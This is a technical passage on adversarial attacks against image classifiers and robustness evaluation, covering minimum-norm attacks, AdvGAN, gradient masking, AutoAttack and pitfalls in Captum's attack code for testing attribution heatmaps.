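The L0 version minimises the number of changed pixels. This count has no useful gradient, so the attack first runs the L2 version on the whole image. It then multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of f at the attacked image to estimate how much that pixel contributed to lowering f. The attack resets the pixel with the smallest estimated contribution to its original value, keeps it fixed and repeats the process until the L2 attack fails. Attack-based attribution methods add up a similar product at each step, so the L0 attack in effect ranks pixels with a crude attribution. Ranking them by the size of the change alone gave results with 1.5 times as many changed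 pixels.

Gradient descent also does badly on the L-infinity norm, which penalises only the largest change. Once it shrinks that change, another becomes the largest, and the two can alternate indefinitely. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold τ. The threshold starts at 1 and falls by 10% each time the attack brings all the changes below it.

On CIFAR-10 with random target classes, the L2 attack's changes had an average length of 0.33, equivalent to changing every value by about 1.5 grey levels. The L0 attack changed 13 pixels on average, compared with 58 for the better of two versions of an earlier method. The L-infinity attack had little advantage over BIM with a search for the smallest successful epsilon, averaging 0.013 against BIM's 0.014. When Carlini and Wagner counted only the easiest target class for each image, BIM did slightly better than the L-infinity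 attack. Searching over epsilon with BIM or PGD is therefore a sensible and simpler choice for an L-infinity distance.

### What the attack did to defensive distillation

Defensive distillation was a prominent defence in 2016. The defender trains a network whose softmax divides the logits by a temperature T, for example 100, and then trains a second network of the same shape on the first one's output probabilities. When the second network is used, the defender sets the temperature back to 1. Its logits are about 100 times larger than usual, so the softmax gives the predicted class a probability of almost exactly 1. The gradient of the loss becomes so small that 32-bit arithmetic often rounds it to zero. Existing attacks relied on this gradient, and the defence reportedly cut their success rate from 95% to 0.5%.

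In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) first broke defensive distillation by slightly modifying a standard attack. Their new attacks then succeeded on every image they tried from MNIST and CIFAR-10, because the penalty uses the logits rather than the softmax output. On MNIST, the distillation temperature had almost no correlation with the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

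Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no value. That slightly overstates the result for CIFAR-10, where distillation raised the average L2 distance from 0.33 to 0.60, but this increase is far from near-immunity. Saliency maps computed from a distilled network's probabilities would suffer from the same vanishing gradients.

### Faster minimum-norm attacks

Most of the computation in the Carlini-Wagner attack comes from repeating a long optimisation for each value of c. Rony and colleagues' attack, DDN (Decoupled Direction and Norm), has no c. At each iteration, it takes a gradient step and rescales the change to a set L2 length. That length shrinks by 5% if the image is already misclassified and grows by 5% otherwise. The altered image therefore stays near the decision boundary while the attack searches for a point on it closer to the original image.

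The table gives Rony and colleagues' results for untargeted attacks on 1,000 images. The Carlini-Wagner attack used nine values of c, with up to 10,000 iterations for each, while DDN ran for 1,000 steps. Both attacks succeeded on every image.

| Dataset | Attack | Mean L2 distance | Gradient computations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 1.396 | 54,007 | 14 minutes |
| MNIST | DDN | 1.424 | 1,000 | 15 seconds |
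| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 0.154 | 36,009 | 30 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN | 0.148 | 1,000 | 48 seconds |
| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner | 0.469 | 21,309 | 35 hours |
| ImageNet | DDN | 0.362 | 1,000 | 99 minutes |

DDN took under ten minutes on ImageNet with 100 steps and found smaller changes than the Carlini-Wagner attack, but it failed on 0.4% of the images.

Two later attacks cover more norms. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* introduced FAB, which repeatedly approximates the boundary as flat and moves toward its closest point in L1, L2 or L-infinity. Pintor and colleagues' FMN (Fast Minimum-Norm) extends DDN's idea to those three norms and L0. Until FMN finds an adversarial example, it estimates the remaining distance by dividing the logit gap by a norm of the gap's gradient, the same calculation as 2/4 and 2/8 in the linear example.

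Pintor and colleagues compared the L2 attacks on Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, with about 1,000 queries per run. When they tuned each attack separately for every image, the median distances were close: 0.61 for FMN, 0.64 for DDN, 0.66 for FAB and 0.67 for Carlini-Wagner. With one setting for all images, which is how most people would run the attacks, DDN and FMN rose only slightly, to 0.66 and 0.67, while FAB rose to 0.77 and Carlini-Wagner to 0.86. The query limit favours the fast attacks, and in both papers the winning attacks were designed by the researchers who ran the comparison. Still, the savings are so large that some bias in the set-up would hardly change which attack to choose.

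Results for the PGD-trained MNIST network show how loose an upper bound can be. Rony and colleagues' long Carlini-Wagner runs gave a median distance of 2.11, and taking the best of three attacks for each image lowered it to 1.83. Pintor and colleagues later got 1.23 with FMN on the same network, so the earlier figures overstated its robustness.

### Searching one parameter with Captum

Captum's MinParamPerturbation similarly searches for the smallest value of a single perturbation parameter that causes a misclassification. The user supplies the perturbation function, the parameter's name, a range and a step size. By default, Captum tries the values in order. It returns the perturbed image and the value it finds, or nothing if no value works. The range excludes its upper end, and the step size limits the precision of the result. Images should be tested one at a time because the default search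 stops as soon as any image in a batch is misclassified.

The tutorial reports a kernel size of 7 for the truck, but another run might return a different size because the blur function picks the strength of the blur at random unless the user fixes it. Making five attempts at each size makes sense for the same reason.

The tutorial's other search, which blacks out squares in order of their attribution scores, returns 304 pixels, but the code also blacks out the square at the cut-off. If the squares' scores are all different, the image that fools the network has 320 black pixels, or 20 of its 64 squares. A user who compares two attribution methods with the same squares gets the same offset for both, so the ranking does not change.

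These values are the smallest only along one chosen path, and a much smaller change in another direction may also fool the model. To approximate the L-infinity distance, the user can pass PGD to the tool and vary the attack's radius. It is best to wrap PGD in a short function that increases the step size with the radius, because a fixed step may be too short to reach the larger radii.

The user can also replace the test for a wrong prediction. For instance, a function that reports failure when the truck probability drops below 0.95 lets the user find the smallest tested budget at which the attack noticeably shifts the output. This budget is a better upper limit for comparing heatmaps than the one at which the class changes.

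### A distance and a nearby image for testing explanations

The distance to the boundary can be used to set the perturbation size in explanation tests. Suppose one image is 0.1 from the boundary in L2 and another is 1.0 away. A perturbation of length 0.09 in the worst direction takes the first image 90% of the way to another class, but the second only 9%. If the first heatmap changes more, the model's own behaviour may be the reason. Perturbing each image by the same fraction of its distance, say a quarter, makes the comparison fairer. The user should still check that each prediction stays the same, because the true distance may be smaller than the one the attack found.

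The attack also supplies a nearly identical image that the model assigns to another class. To compare heatmaps for the pair, the user should explain the same output for both, most naturally the logit gap between the two classes. In the linear example, the saliency map of this gap is the same for both inputs because the gradient is constant, even though the prediction changes. With the same reference for both inputs, the integrated gradients scores do change, by (−1.125, −0.5, −0.125, −0.125, −0.125). These changes sum to −2 because the attack closed a logit gap of 2.

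For any network, completeness requires the total attribution score to fall by the size of the gap, so a map of the differences shows where the attribution method places the loss. If much of the loss is on pixels that the attack barely changed, the method may be unstable, or the small changes elsewhere may have altered how the network uses those pixels. Boundary-based attribution methods use a point on the decision boundary as the reference.

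The full Carlini-Wagner attack takes negligible time for a dozen small images. On ImageNet, it averaged about two minutes per image in Rony and colleagues' test on a 2018-era graphics card. Each image took about 21,000 gradient computations, compared with 50 for integrated gradients at Captum's default setting. DDN or FMN is better for a whole test set. The Carlini-Wagner attack remains useful when the second image should belong clearly to its new class, because κ directly sets that class's lead. That image is farther from the original, so more of the difference between the heatmaps may come from the larger change in the input.

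## Training a generator of perturbations with AdvGAN

FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack compute each image's perturbation from scratch. AdvGAN instead trains a neural network, the generator, on many images. The trained generator then produces a perturbation for any new image in one forward pass. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) calls this setting semi-whitebox, because the attacker needs the classifier's gradients during training but no access to the classifier afterwards.

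### Two networks and three losses

AdvGAN is named after generative adversarial networks (GANs), a method of producing realistic images by training two networks against each other. In AdvGAN, the generator G takes an image x and outputs a perturbation G(x) of the same size, so the attacked image is x + G(x). The second network, the discriminator D, estimates the probability that an image is unmodified. Training also uses the classifier f, whose weights stay fixed.

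The generator's loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{GAN} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{hinge}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{GAN} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log\big(1 - D(x+G(x))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{hinge} = \mathbb{E}_x \max\big(0, \|G(x)\|_2 - c\big)$$

The first term measures how far the classifier is from the wrong prediction the attacker wants. Xiao and colleagues use the Carlini-Wagner logit difference for this term. The second term falls as the discriminator becomes more likely to classify the attacked images as real. The third is zero when the perturbation's L2 length is at most c, and otherwise grows with the excess over c. The constants α and β weight the last two terms.

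Suppose the attacker wants trucks classified as ships. After the perturbation, one truck image has a truck logit of 13 and a ship logit of 4, so the first term is 9. The discriminator gives the clean image a probability of 0.9 and the perturbed one 0.2, so the second term is ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 = −0.33. The perturbation has a length of 1.8 and c is 1.5, so the third term is 0.3. With α at 1 and β at 10, the loss is 9 − 0.33 + 3 = 11.67.

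The program averages this loss over a batch of images (128 in the original experiments). It then adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise the GAN term and the generator's weights to lower the whole loss. If the next perturbation raised the discriminator's output for the attacked truck from 0.2 to 0.5, the GAN term would fall to −0.80. In practice, Xiao and colleagues used a least-squares version of this term because it makes training more stable.

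Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *GE-AdvGAN*, use the chain rule to show how the classifier influences the generator's weights W:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{adv}}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{adv}}{\partial (x+G(x))}\cdot\frac{\partial G(x)}{\partial W}$$

The first factor is a gradient with respect to pixel values, as in FGSM. FGSM applies this gradient to a single image, while AdvGAN uses it to improve generator weights shared across all images.

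The hinge term only discourages long perturbations, so it doesn't guarantee an L-infinity budget. The user can clip the output or build the limit into the generator. *GENADA* (2026), which attacks time-series models, builds in the limit by passing the generator's output through tanh and multiplying the result by epsilon. After training, it replaces tanh with the sign function, so the largest change is exactly epsilon.

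### Training against a copy of the victim

An attacker who can see only the victim's output probabilities lacks the gradients AdvGAN needs to train its generator. Xiao and colleagues therefore train a second classifier to reproduce the victim's outputs, a process called distillation, and then train the generator against this copy.

In the static version, the attacker trains the copy once, on ordinary images. The copy may then match the victim on those images but differ on perturbed ones, so the generator may exploit weaknesses that only the copy has. In the dynamic version, the attacker alternates between improving the generator against the current copy and updating the copy. To update it, the attacker queries the victim with the new perturbed images and trains the copy to match the victim's outputs on both these and the original images.

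The table gives the share of attacks that fooled the victim, within a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Victim | Dataset | Static copy | Dynamic copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | MNIST | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| Model B | MNIST | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| Model C | MNIST | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| ResNet-32 | CIFAR-10 | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| Wide ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 13.3% | 81.8% |

Dynamic distillation improves the attack most against the models on which the static attack is weakest. The static attack does best against Model C, which has the same architecture as the copy. Xiao and colleagues summarise the MNIST success rates as above 90% for dynamic distillation and 30% for static, but 30% is the lowest of three very different static results.

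"Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks" also claims that this attack does not depend on transferability. That seems too strong, since the copy is a surrogate model and the perturbations still have to transfer to the victim. The queries make the copy a much better surrogate, but they require repeated access to the victim during training.

### The other experiments

With white-box access during training, AdvGAN fooled an MNIST classifier 98.3% of the time. Without the discriminator, the success rate was 91.1%, and when a plain L2 norm penalty also replaced the hinge term, it was 86.2%. It is odd that the discriminator, which rewards realism, also makes the attack more successful. Xiao and colleagues give one figure for each version, so some of the gap may come from variation between training runs.

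"Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks" tested AdvGAN against Inception v3 on 100 ImageNet images, each aimed at a random wrong class, and all 100 attacks succeeded. Fifty online workers then viewed pairs of clean and attacked images, with two seconds to look before choosing the more realistic one. They picked the attacked image in 49.4% of 500 choices, about what guessing would give. However, the perturbation budget was only 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. People would probably have trouble seeing any perturbation that small, so the study is weak evidence that the discriminator makes images look more natural.

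Xiao and colleagues also tested whether adversarially trained networks resist the attack. They trained the generator against an undefended network and tried its images on defended versions. AdvGAN succeeded more often than both FGSM and an optimisation-based attack in 14 of 15 comparisons. The exception was an MNIST network on which FGSM succeeded 9.0% of the time and AdvGAN 6.6%. The defences still stopped most AdvGAN attacks, which succeeded 5.6% to 18.7% of the time on MNIST and 13.9% to 29.5% on CIFAR-10.

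### What the 92.76% measures

AdvGAN's best-known result comes from *mnist challenge*, a public contest that Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set up to attack an adversarially trained network with secret weights. Contestants submitted the 10,000 MNIST test images with each pixel changed by at most 0.3. The organisers ranked the entries by the network's accuracy on these images, so lower accuracy meant a better attack.

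AdvGAN took first place among the black-box attacks, leaving the network with an accuracy of 92.76%, or 724 errors on 10,000 images. The runner-up, which ran PGD against three adversarially trained copies of the network, left an accuracy of 93.54%, or 78 fewer errors.

The original paper's abstract says that the attack placed first "with 92.76% accuracy", which is easy to misread because the figure is the network's accuracy under attack. The GE-AdvGAN paper, by Zhu and colleagues, calls it a 92.76% attack success rate, which makes a small effect on a robust network look like near-total failure.

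The paper's white-box figure of 88.93% is also the accuracy that remained after the attack, here on a public version of the network. PGD left the same network at 93.66%, though a weak PGD setting probably explains some of that difference. On the formerly secret network, whose weights the organisers later released, 100 steps of PGD left 92.52%, and 50 random restarts lowered this to 89.62%. AdvGAN was still competitive with the best entry on that white-box leaderboard, a search that used far more computation and left 88.00%.

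### Later generators and diffusion models

Much of the later work is aimed at making generators transfer better. *NODE-AdvGAN* (2024) criticises AdvGAN for limited transfer and for perturbations large enough to spoil the image's appearance. An early revision, *AdvGAN++* (2019), gives the generator the classifier's internal features instead of the image and reports higher success rates than AdvGAN.

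GE-AdvGAN replaces the usual training gradient with the sign of the average pixel gradient over several copies of the attacked image, each with randomly altered frequencies. This makes the generator depend less on the details of a single surrogate. The trained generator still needs only one forward pass.

Other researchers changed the objective. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) trains the generator to move an image's internal features, as computed by networks trained on unlabelled images, as far as possible from their original values. Training on features appears to help transfer. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, the feature-based generator LTP averaged a 75% success rate, compared with 52% for GE-AdvGAN. The generator and discriminator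 are also used beyond classification, as in *SEBA* (2025), which attacks systems that choose actions from images.

*NAT* (2025) reports that feature-based generators produce nearly the same pattern whatever the input, because they disrupt only a few neurons that respond to similar concepts. This weakness matters for testing explanations. NAT instead trains its generator to disrupt a chosen neuron.

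Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, led to a different kind of attack. Many of these attacks are unrestricted. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) defines this as replacing the limit on the norm with a requirement that the image stay natural and keep its meaning. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *IDATA*. The program encodes the image in a compressed form, adds some noise, and inserts a small change. It then removes the noise, decodes the image and computes the surrogate's loss. It sends the gradient back through all the denoising steps to improve the change, then repeats the process.

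The diffusion model is already trained, but the attack still has to optimise each image separately. Memory use also grows roughly in proportion to the number of denoising steps, because the program stores every intermediate state. Pan and colleagues make each step exactly reversible, so the program can reconstruct these states and memory use stays constant. Each reversible step runs the noise-predicting network twice, so the method saves memory but not computation.

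Diffusion attacks mainly improve the appearance of the altered images. Pan and colleagues also credit them with better transfer, but the evidence is mixed. DiffAttack, one of the best known, averaged 48% in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, and they conclude that its emphasis on imperceptible changes lowers its success on other models. The lack of a fixed perturbation budget is also a drawback for testing explanations, since the heatmap may change simply because the picture did.

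### When training pays off

Xiao and colleagues measured how long each method took to attack 1,000 images. AdvGAN took less than 0.01 seconds, FGSM 0.06 seconds and the optimisation-based attack more than three hours. These times exclude the generator's training. If training took an hour, AdvGAN would have to attack at least 60 million images before its total time fell below FGSM's.

The comparison is different for slower attacks. Suppose training makes 60 passes over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and computes one classifier gradient per image in each pass, or 3 million gradients in total. The table shows how many images each per-image attack could process with 3 million gradients.

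| Per-image attack | Gradients per image | Images for 3 million gradients |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 3,000,000 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 150,000 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| PGD, 100 steps with 50 restarts | 5,000 | 600 |
| Carlini-Wagner, long runs | 36,009 | 83 |

For the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 20-step PGD needs 200,000 gradients, so training a generator would take fifteen times as many. The true ratio of computation is higher because this count excludes running and updating the generator and discriminator. The user also has to train again for each new classifier and, since the generator's only input is the image, for each new target class. AdvGAN makes sense for attacking the same model many times, for example with a constant stream of new images.

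### Using AdvGAN to test explanations

A trained generator can quickly supply perturbed versions of a whole dataset, but how much this reduces total computation depends on the attribution method. Comparing two integrated gradients heatmaps takes 100 gradients at Captum's default of 50 steps each. Adding 20-step PGD brings the total to 120, so replacing PGD with a generator removes only a sixth of the gradients. Two saliency maps take 2 gradients, so the same replacement cuts the total from 22 to 2.

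AdvGAN's perturbations depend on what worked across the training images, so they can expose an unstable heatmap that a step along the local gradient would miss.

The user should check whether the generator has the problem NAT describes before treating a thousand perturbed images as a thousand separate tests. One way is to swap the perturbations between images. If they fool the classifier about as often after the swap, the generator has probably learned one general pattern, and the test mostly shows how the heatmaps respond to that pattern.

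Comparing heatmaps requires the prediction to stay steady, so the user can scale each perturbation down, say to a quarter of its size, and discard the images whose prediction still changes. The scaled perturbation is unlikely to be the most damaging one of its size, because the generator was not trained to produce perturbations that small.

Computing an attribution from the attack is harder because it requires a series of small steps, and AdvGAN makes one jump. Suppose a model has a single feature x and outputs x². Moving x from 1 to 1.5 raises the output by 1.25, but multiplying the initial slope of 2 by the change in x gives only 1.0. Taking ten steps of 0.05 and recomputing the slope at each one gives a total of 1.225. A single jump can therefore leave a large completeness error, which is the gap between the total attribution and the change in output.

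Zhu and colleagues do not explain how AdvGAN would serve as an update method in ABE. They tested only some of the attacks with AttEXplore, one of the toolkit's attribution methods, and do not say whether AdvGAN was among them. This omission is surprising because all five also worked with two other researchers on a successor to GE-AdvGAN, which *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with GE-AdvGAN+* presents (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

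In principle, there are two ways to get small steps. One, which Zhu and colleagues mention for attacks in general, is to run the attack first and then accumulate gradients along the straight line from the original image to the attacked one. This would work with AdvGAN's output. The other is to apply a generator repeatedly, as one version of GENADA does for time series. However, an AdvGAN generator trained only on clean images would then receive images it had already perturbed, and its later steps might be poor.

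## Checking whether a failed attack shows robustness

When an attack fails, the model may be robust within the budget, or the attack may have missed adversarial examples. A common reason for missing them is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients are useless to the attacker, so the model looks robust when it is not.

### A saturated softmax

Suppose a network with two classes gives a picture a logit of 13 for "truck" and 4 for "ship". The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then

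$$\nabla_x L = p_{ship}\,\big(\nabla_x Z_{ship} - \nabla_x Z_{truck}\big)$$

The truck logit is 9 higher than the ship logit, so p_ship is about 0.00012 and all the slopes are small. FGSM and PGD still work, because they use only the signs of the slopes.

Multiplying both logits by 20 is a milder version of what defensive distillation does. The higher logit stays higher for every image, so the network makes the same predictions and has the same adversarial examples. But the lead is now 180 and p_ship is about 10⁻⁷⁸, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Every slope is then zero, and both attacks return the clean picture.

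*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, by Croce and Hein, shows that an attack can fail even when a network isn't robust, using a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Nearly all the gradients were zero, and 100 steps of PGD had little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective without changing any of the network's decisions.

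Croce and Hein also propose a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{Z_y - \max_{i\neq y} Z_i}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}}$$

Here Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the network had a third class, "car", with a logit of 1, the DLR loss would be −(13 − 4)/(13 − 1) = −0.75, and it would still be −0.75 if every logit were multiplied by 20. The Carlini-Wagner logit difference also avoids the softmax, but it grows with the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle still make an attack that uses it fail.

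### Defences that relied on masking

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Seven appeared robust because their gradients were masked. Its attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other partially, within the budgets the designers had set.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips a digit, so the gradient carries no useful information. Combined with adversarial training, this defence appeared to keep 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 0.031, about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the prediction but replaced it with a smooth ramp to compute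 the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, below the 47% they measured for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training without the encoding.

One defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random choice was a poor guide to the next. The designers' strongest attack reduced its accuracy to 32.8%, and they thought attacking over many more random choices was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to zero by averaging gradients over random draws.

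In other defences, a long chain of computations makes the gradient vanish or explode. The two defences that did not rely on gradient masking both used adversarial training.

### Four checks

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* lists checks that have exposed faulty evaluations, and warns that an ineffective defence could pass all of them. Four are practical for attribution toolkit users, and it makes sense to run them in the order below because the early ones are quick to run.

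**More steps and restarts.** If doubling the number of steps raises the success rate, the attack had not converged. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps of one grey level. The same guide recommends trying at least ten random starts. If PGD does worse than FGSM, it is probably stuck or wrongly set up. The network with the multiplied logits would still pass the step-doubling check, because extra steps make no difference when every slope is zero.

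**A very large epsilon** should reduce accuracy to the level of guessing, which is 10% for ten equally common classes. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an epsilon of 0.5 is large enough, because the attacker can then make every image the same grey. The equivalent on the −1 to 1 scale in Captum's tutorial is 1.0. The step size should grow with epsilon. The network with the multiplied logits fails this check because PGD returns the clean image at any epsilon.

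This check alone would have cast doubt on Sabre, a defence accepted at a leading security conference. Carlini (2024) points out in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* that Sabre's designers reported 92.66% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.5. They also reported higher accuracy under some attacks than with no attack.

A gradient-free attack should not beat a gradient-based one, because an attacker with the gradients can do everything an attacker without them can. This can be checked with an attack such as Square Attack, a random search that needs only the model's output scores. On Atzmon and colleagues' network, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 48.0%, while a strong version of PGD with cross-entropy loss reduced it only to 79.7%, so the PGD result overstated the network's robustness.

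Small violations are less alarming. Croce and Hein found that Square Attack beat the gradient attacks on eight of nine MNIST networks, often by one or two percentage points. The gradient attacks could have been stronger there, but their results were roughly right. Square Attack can also fail badly, especially on networks with random components. One such network kept 79% accuracy under Square Attack but only 49% under a version of PGD that averages gradients. A gradient-free attack that finds nothing is therefore only moderate evidence that the gradients are sound.

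For a transfer attack, the surrogate should be as similar as possible to the model under study, ideally the same network without its defence. If perturbations from the surrogate succeed more often than the white-box attack, the white-box attack is failing to find adversarial examples that exist. In the designers' own evaluation of thermometer encoding, accuracy was 67% under a transfer attack and 80% under their white-box attack, which was already evidence of gradient masking.

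For the last two checks, the user should compare the attacks image by image, because two attacks with the same success rate may succeed on different images. They should investigate the images where only the attack with less information about the model succeeds.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines several of these checks into one procedure, and the user sets only the norm and the budget. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

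Two of the attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of twice epsilon and checks progress at fixed points, after 22, 41 and 57 of 100 steps and then more often. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far. One version uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a targeted form of DLR against nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack is FAB, the minimum-norm attack, also with nine target classes, and the fourth is Square Attack with 5,000 queries.

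The table shows the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks under each attack, at budgets of 8/255 or 0.031. The networks come from Mądry et al., Atzmon et al., Pang et al. and Chan et al.

| Network | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Atzmon | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
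| Pang | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Chan | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |

On Mądry and colleagues' network, the three gradient attacks give similar results and Square Attack does worse, as expected when gradient attacks work properly. On Pang and colleagues' network, the cross-entropy attack almost always fails, although the network has no robustness at this perturbation budget. On Chan and colleagues' network, FAB and Square Attack do badly, while Auto-PGD succeeds almost every time. The DLR attack is the most dependable across all the networks, never falling more than 12 percentage points behind the best attack.

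Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. For 48 of them, it gave a lower accuracy than the designers had reported, by more than ten points in 13 cases. For the other network, the accuracy was 0.03 points higher. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. It does not replace an adaptive attack, one designed against a particular defence, and Carlini criticises Sabre's designers for treating it as a replacement.

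*RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard that ranks robust models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. By the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard covered more than 120 models and gave both the AutoAttack accuracy and the best known accuracy for each, because other attacks sometimes find adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness, but criticises it for leaving out ordinary models. The newest robust models still have substantially lower clean accuracy than ordinary models, especially on CIFAR-100. AutoAttack is also still used routinely outside the leaderboard. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) applies it to 1,024 images per model.

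Someone testing their own attack can calibrate it on a model that has already been evaluated with a strong attack. AutoAttack leaves Mądry and colleagues' network with 44.0% accuracy, so if their PGD leaves 60% at the same budget, the fault is in their attack. An undefended network is an even simpler control, because a working attack at 8/255 should fool it on almost every image.

### One attack, several implementations

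Attacks with the same name can give very different results in different libraries. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and from the original authors' code. It kept each library's default settings with few exceptions and limited every attack to 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting forward and backward passes separately.

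Their score compares an attack with the best result that any of the implementations found for each image:

$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

Here ρ is the model's clean accuracy, and A is the area under the attack's curve of accuracy against budget. A* is the same area for the best results combined, and ε₀ is the budget at which those combined results bring accuracy to zero. If ρ is 0.9, ε₀ is 1, A* is 0.3 and A is 0.45, the score is 0.45/0.6, or 75%.

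On CIFAR-10, the original code for Auto-PGD in the L1 norm scored 90.9%, while the version in ART scored 26%. ART's version makes five random starts by default and the original makes one, so ART's version used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets. The gap therefore comes from default settings under a fixed limit on passes, and it might shrink or disappear with unlimited computation.

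For the same attack on ImageNet in L-infinity, the original code scored 39.1%, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues note that the original used cross-entropy loss and AdvLib used DLR loss, but they did not test whether this explains the whole difference.

The best results mostly came from AdvLib, Foolbox and the attacks' original implementations. ART's large selection is useful, but a user who needs one particular attack at full strength should compare ART's version with another implementation. Captum was not among the six libraries. Captum's PGD uses a fixed step size, which none of the top-ranked attacks do.

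### Captum's code as a case

Errors in attack code can have the same effect as gradient masking. Carlini broke four successive versions of Sabre by changing about one line each time. In the second version, a faulty rounding function had a negative slope almost everywhere, so the gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples. In the fourth, PGD raised accuracy to 100%, but when Carlini put a minus sign in front of the step size, accuracy fell to 4%.

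Captum's FGSM can take a step in the wrong direction too. Its default loss is −log z, where z is the model's output for the correct class, and the gradient of this loss is

$$\nabla_x(-\log z) = -\frac{1}{z}\,\nabla_x z$$

If z is a probability, it is positive and the attack lowers it, as intended. If z is a logit, it can be negative, which makes the gradient −1/z positive, so the attack raises z and strengthens the correct class. The logarithm of a negative number is undefined, but PyTorch computes the gradient from 1/z, which stays finite, so the program runs without an error message.

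For a single FGSM step, only the logit of the starting image matters. Captum's tutorial starts from a truck logit of 13.05, so the step goes the right way. PGD recomputes the gradient after each step and can get stuck. Suppose the truck logit is 1.9, the next-highest logit stays at −3, and each step changes the truck logit by 0.5. The truck logit falls to 1.4, 0.9, 0.4 and −0.1, then alternates between 0.4 and −0.1. It never falls below −3, so the prediction stays "truck" however many steps the user allows.

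Targeted attacks are more prone to this problem because the target class often starts with a negative logit, which makes the attack move away from the target from the first step. Some PyTorch models return log-probabilities, which are never positive, so the default untargeted attack strengthens the correct class at every step. Passing `torch.nn.CrossEntropyLoss(reduction='none')` as the loss function fixes this for models that return either logits or log-probabilities.

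Captum's FGSM also leaves a pixel value unchanged if its slope is below one millionth, which matters most for confident models. At the truck's probability of 0.9997, the slopes of the cross-entropy loss contain a factor of 0.0003, so FGSM changes a pixel value only if this would alter the truck's lead over the other classes by more than about 0.003 logits per unit. The user can remove this threshold by setting the attribute `zero_thresh` to zero. For PGD, the attribute belongs to the FGSM object inside it. If the slopes are exactly zero, the user needs a loss based on logits instead, such as DLR or the Carlini-Wagner difference.

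To run PGD with restarts in Captum, the user has to pass `random_start=True` and keep the most damaging result for each image. With the L2 option, the random start will probably cause an error on a graphics card, because the code creates the random distances in main memory.

Captum still uses sign steps for L2 attacks, and these become very long on large images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a step size of 0.01 gives an L2 length of 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9. This exceeds the L2 budget of 3 that Croce and Hein use for ImageNet. A step of length 0.75, a quarter of that budget, requires a step size of 0.75 / √150,528, or about 0.0019.

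That corrects the step's length, but its direction is still wrong. If 1% of the values share nearly all the slope equally and the rest have tiny slopes above the threshold, a sign step raises the loss by about a tenth as much as a gradient step of the same length. The better remedy is an attack that follows the gradient itself in L2, such as DDN or the L2 version of Auto-PGD.

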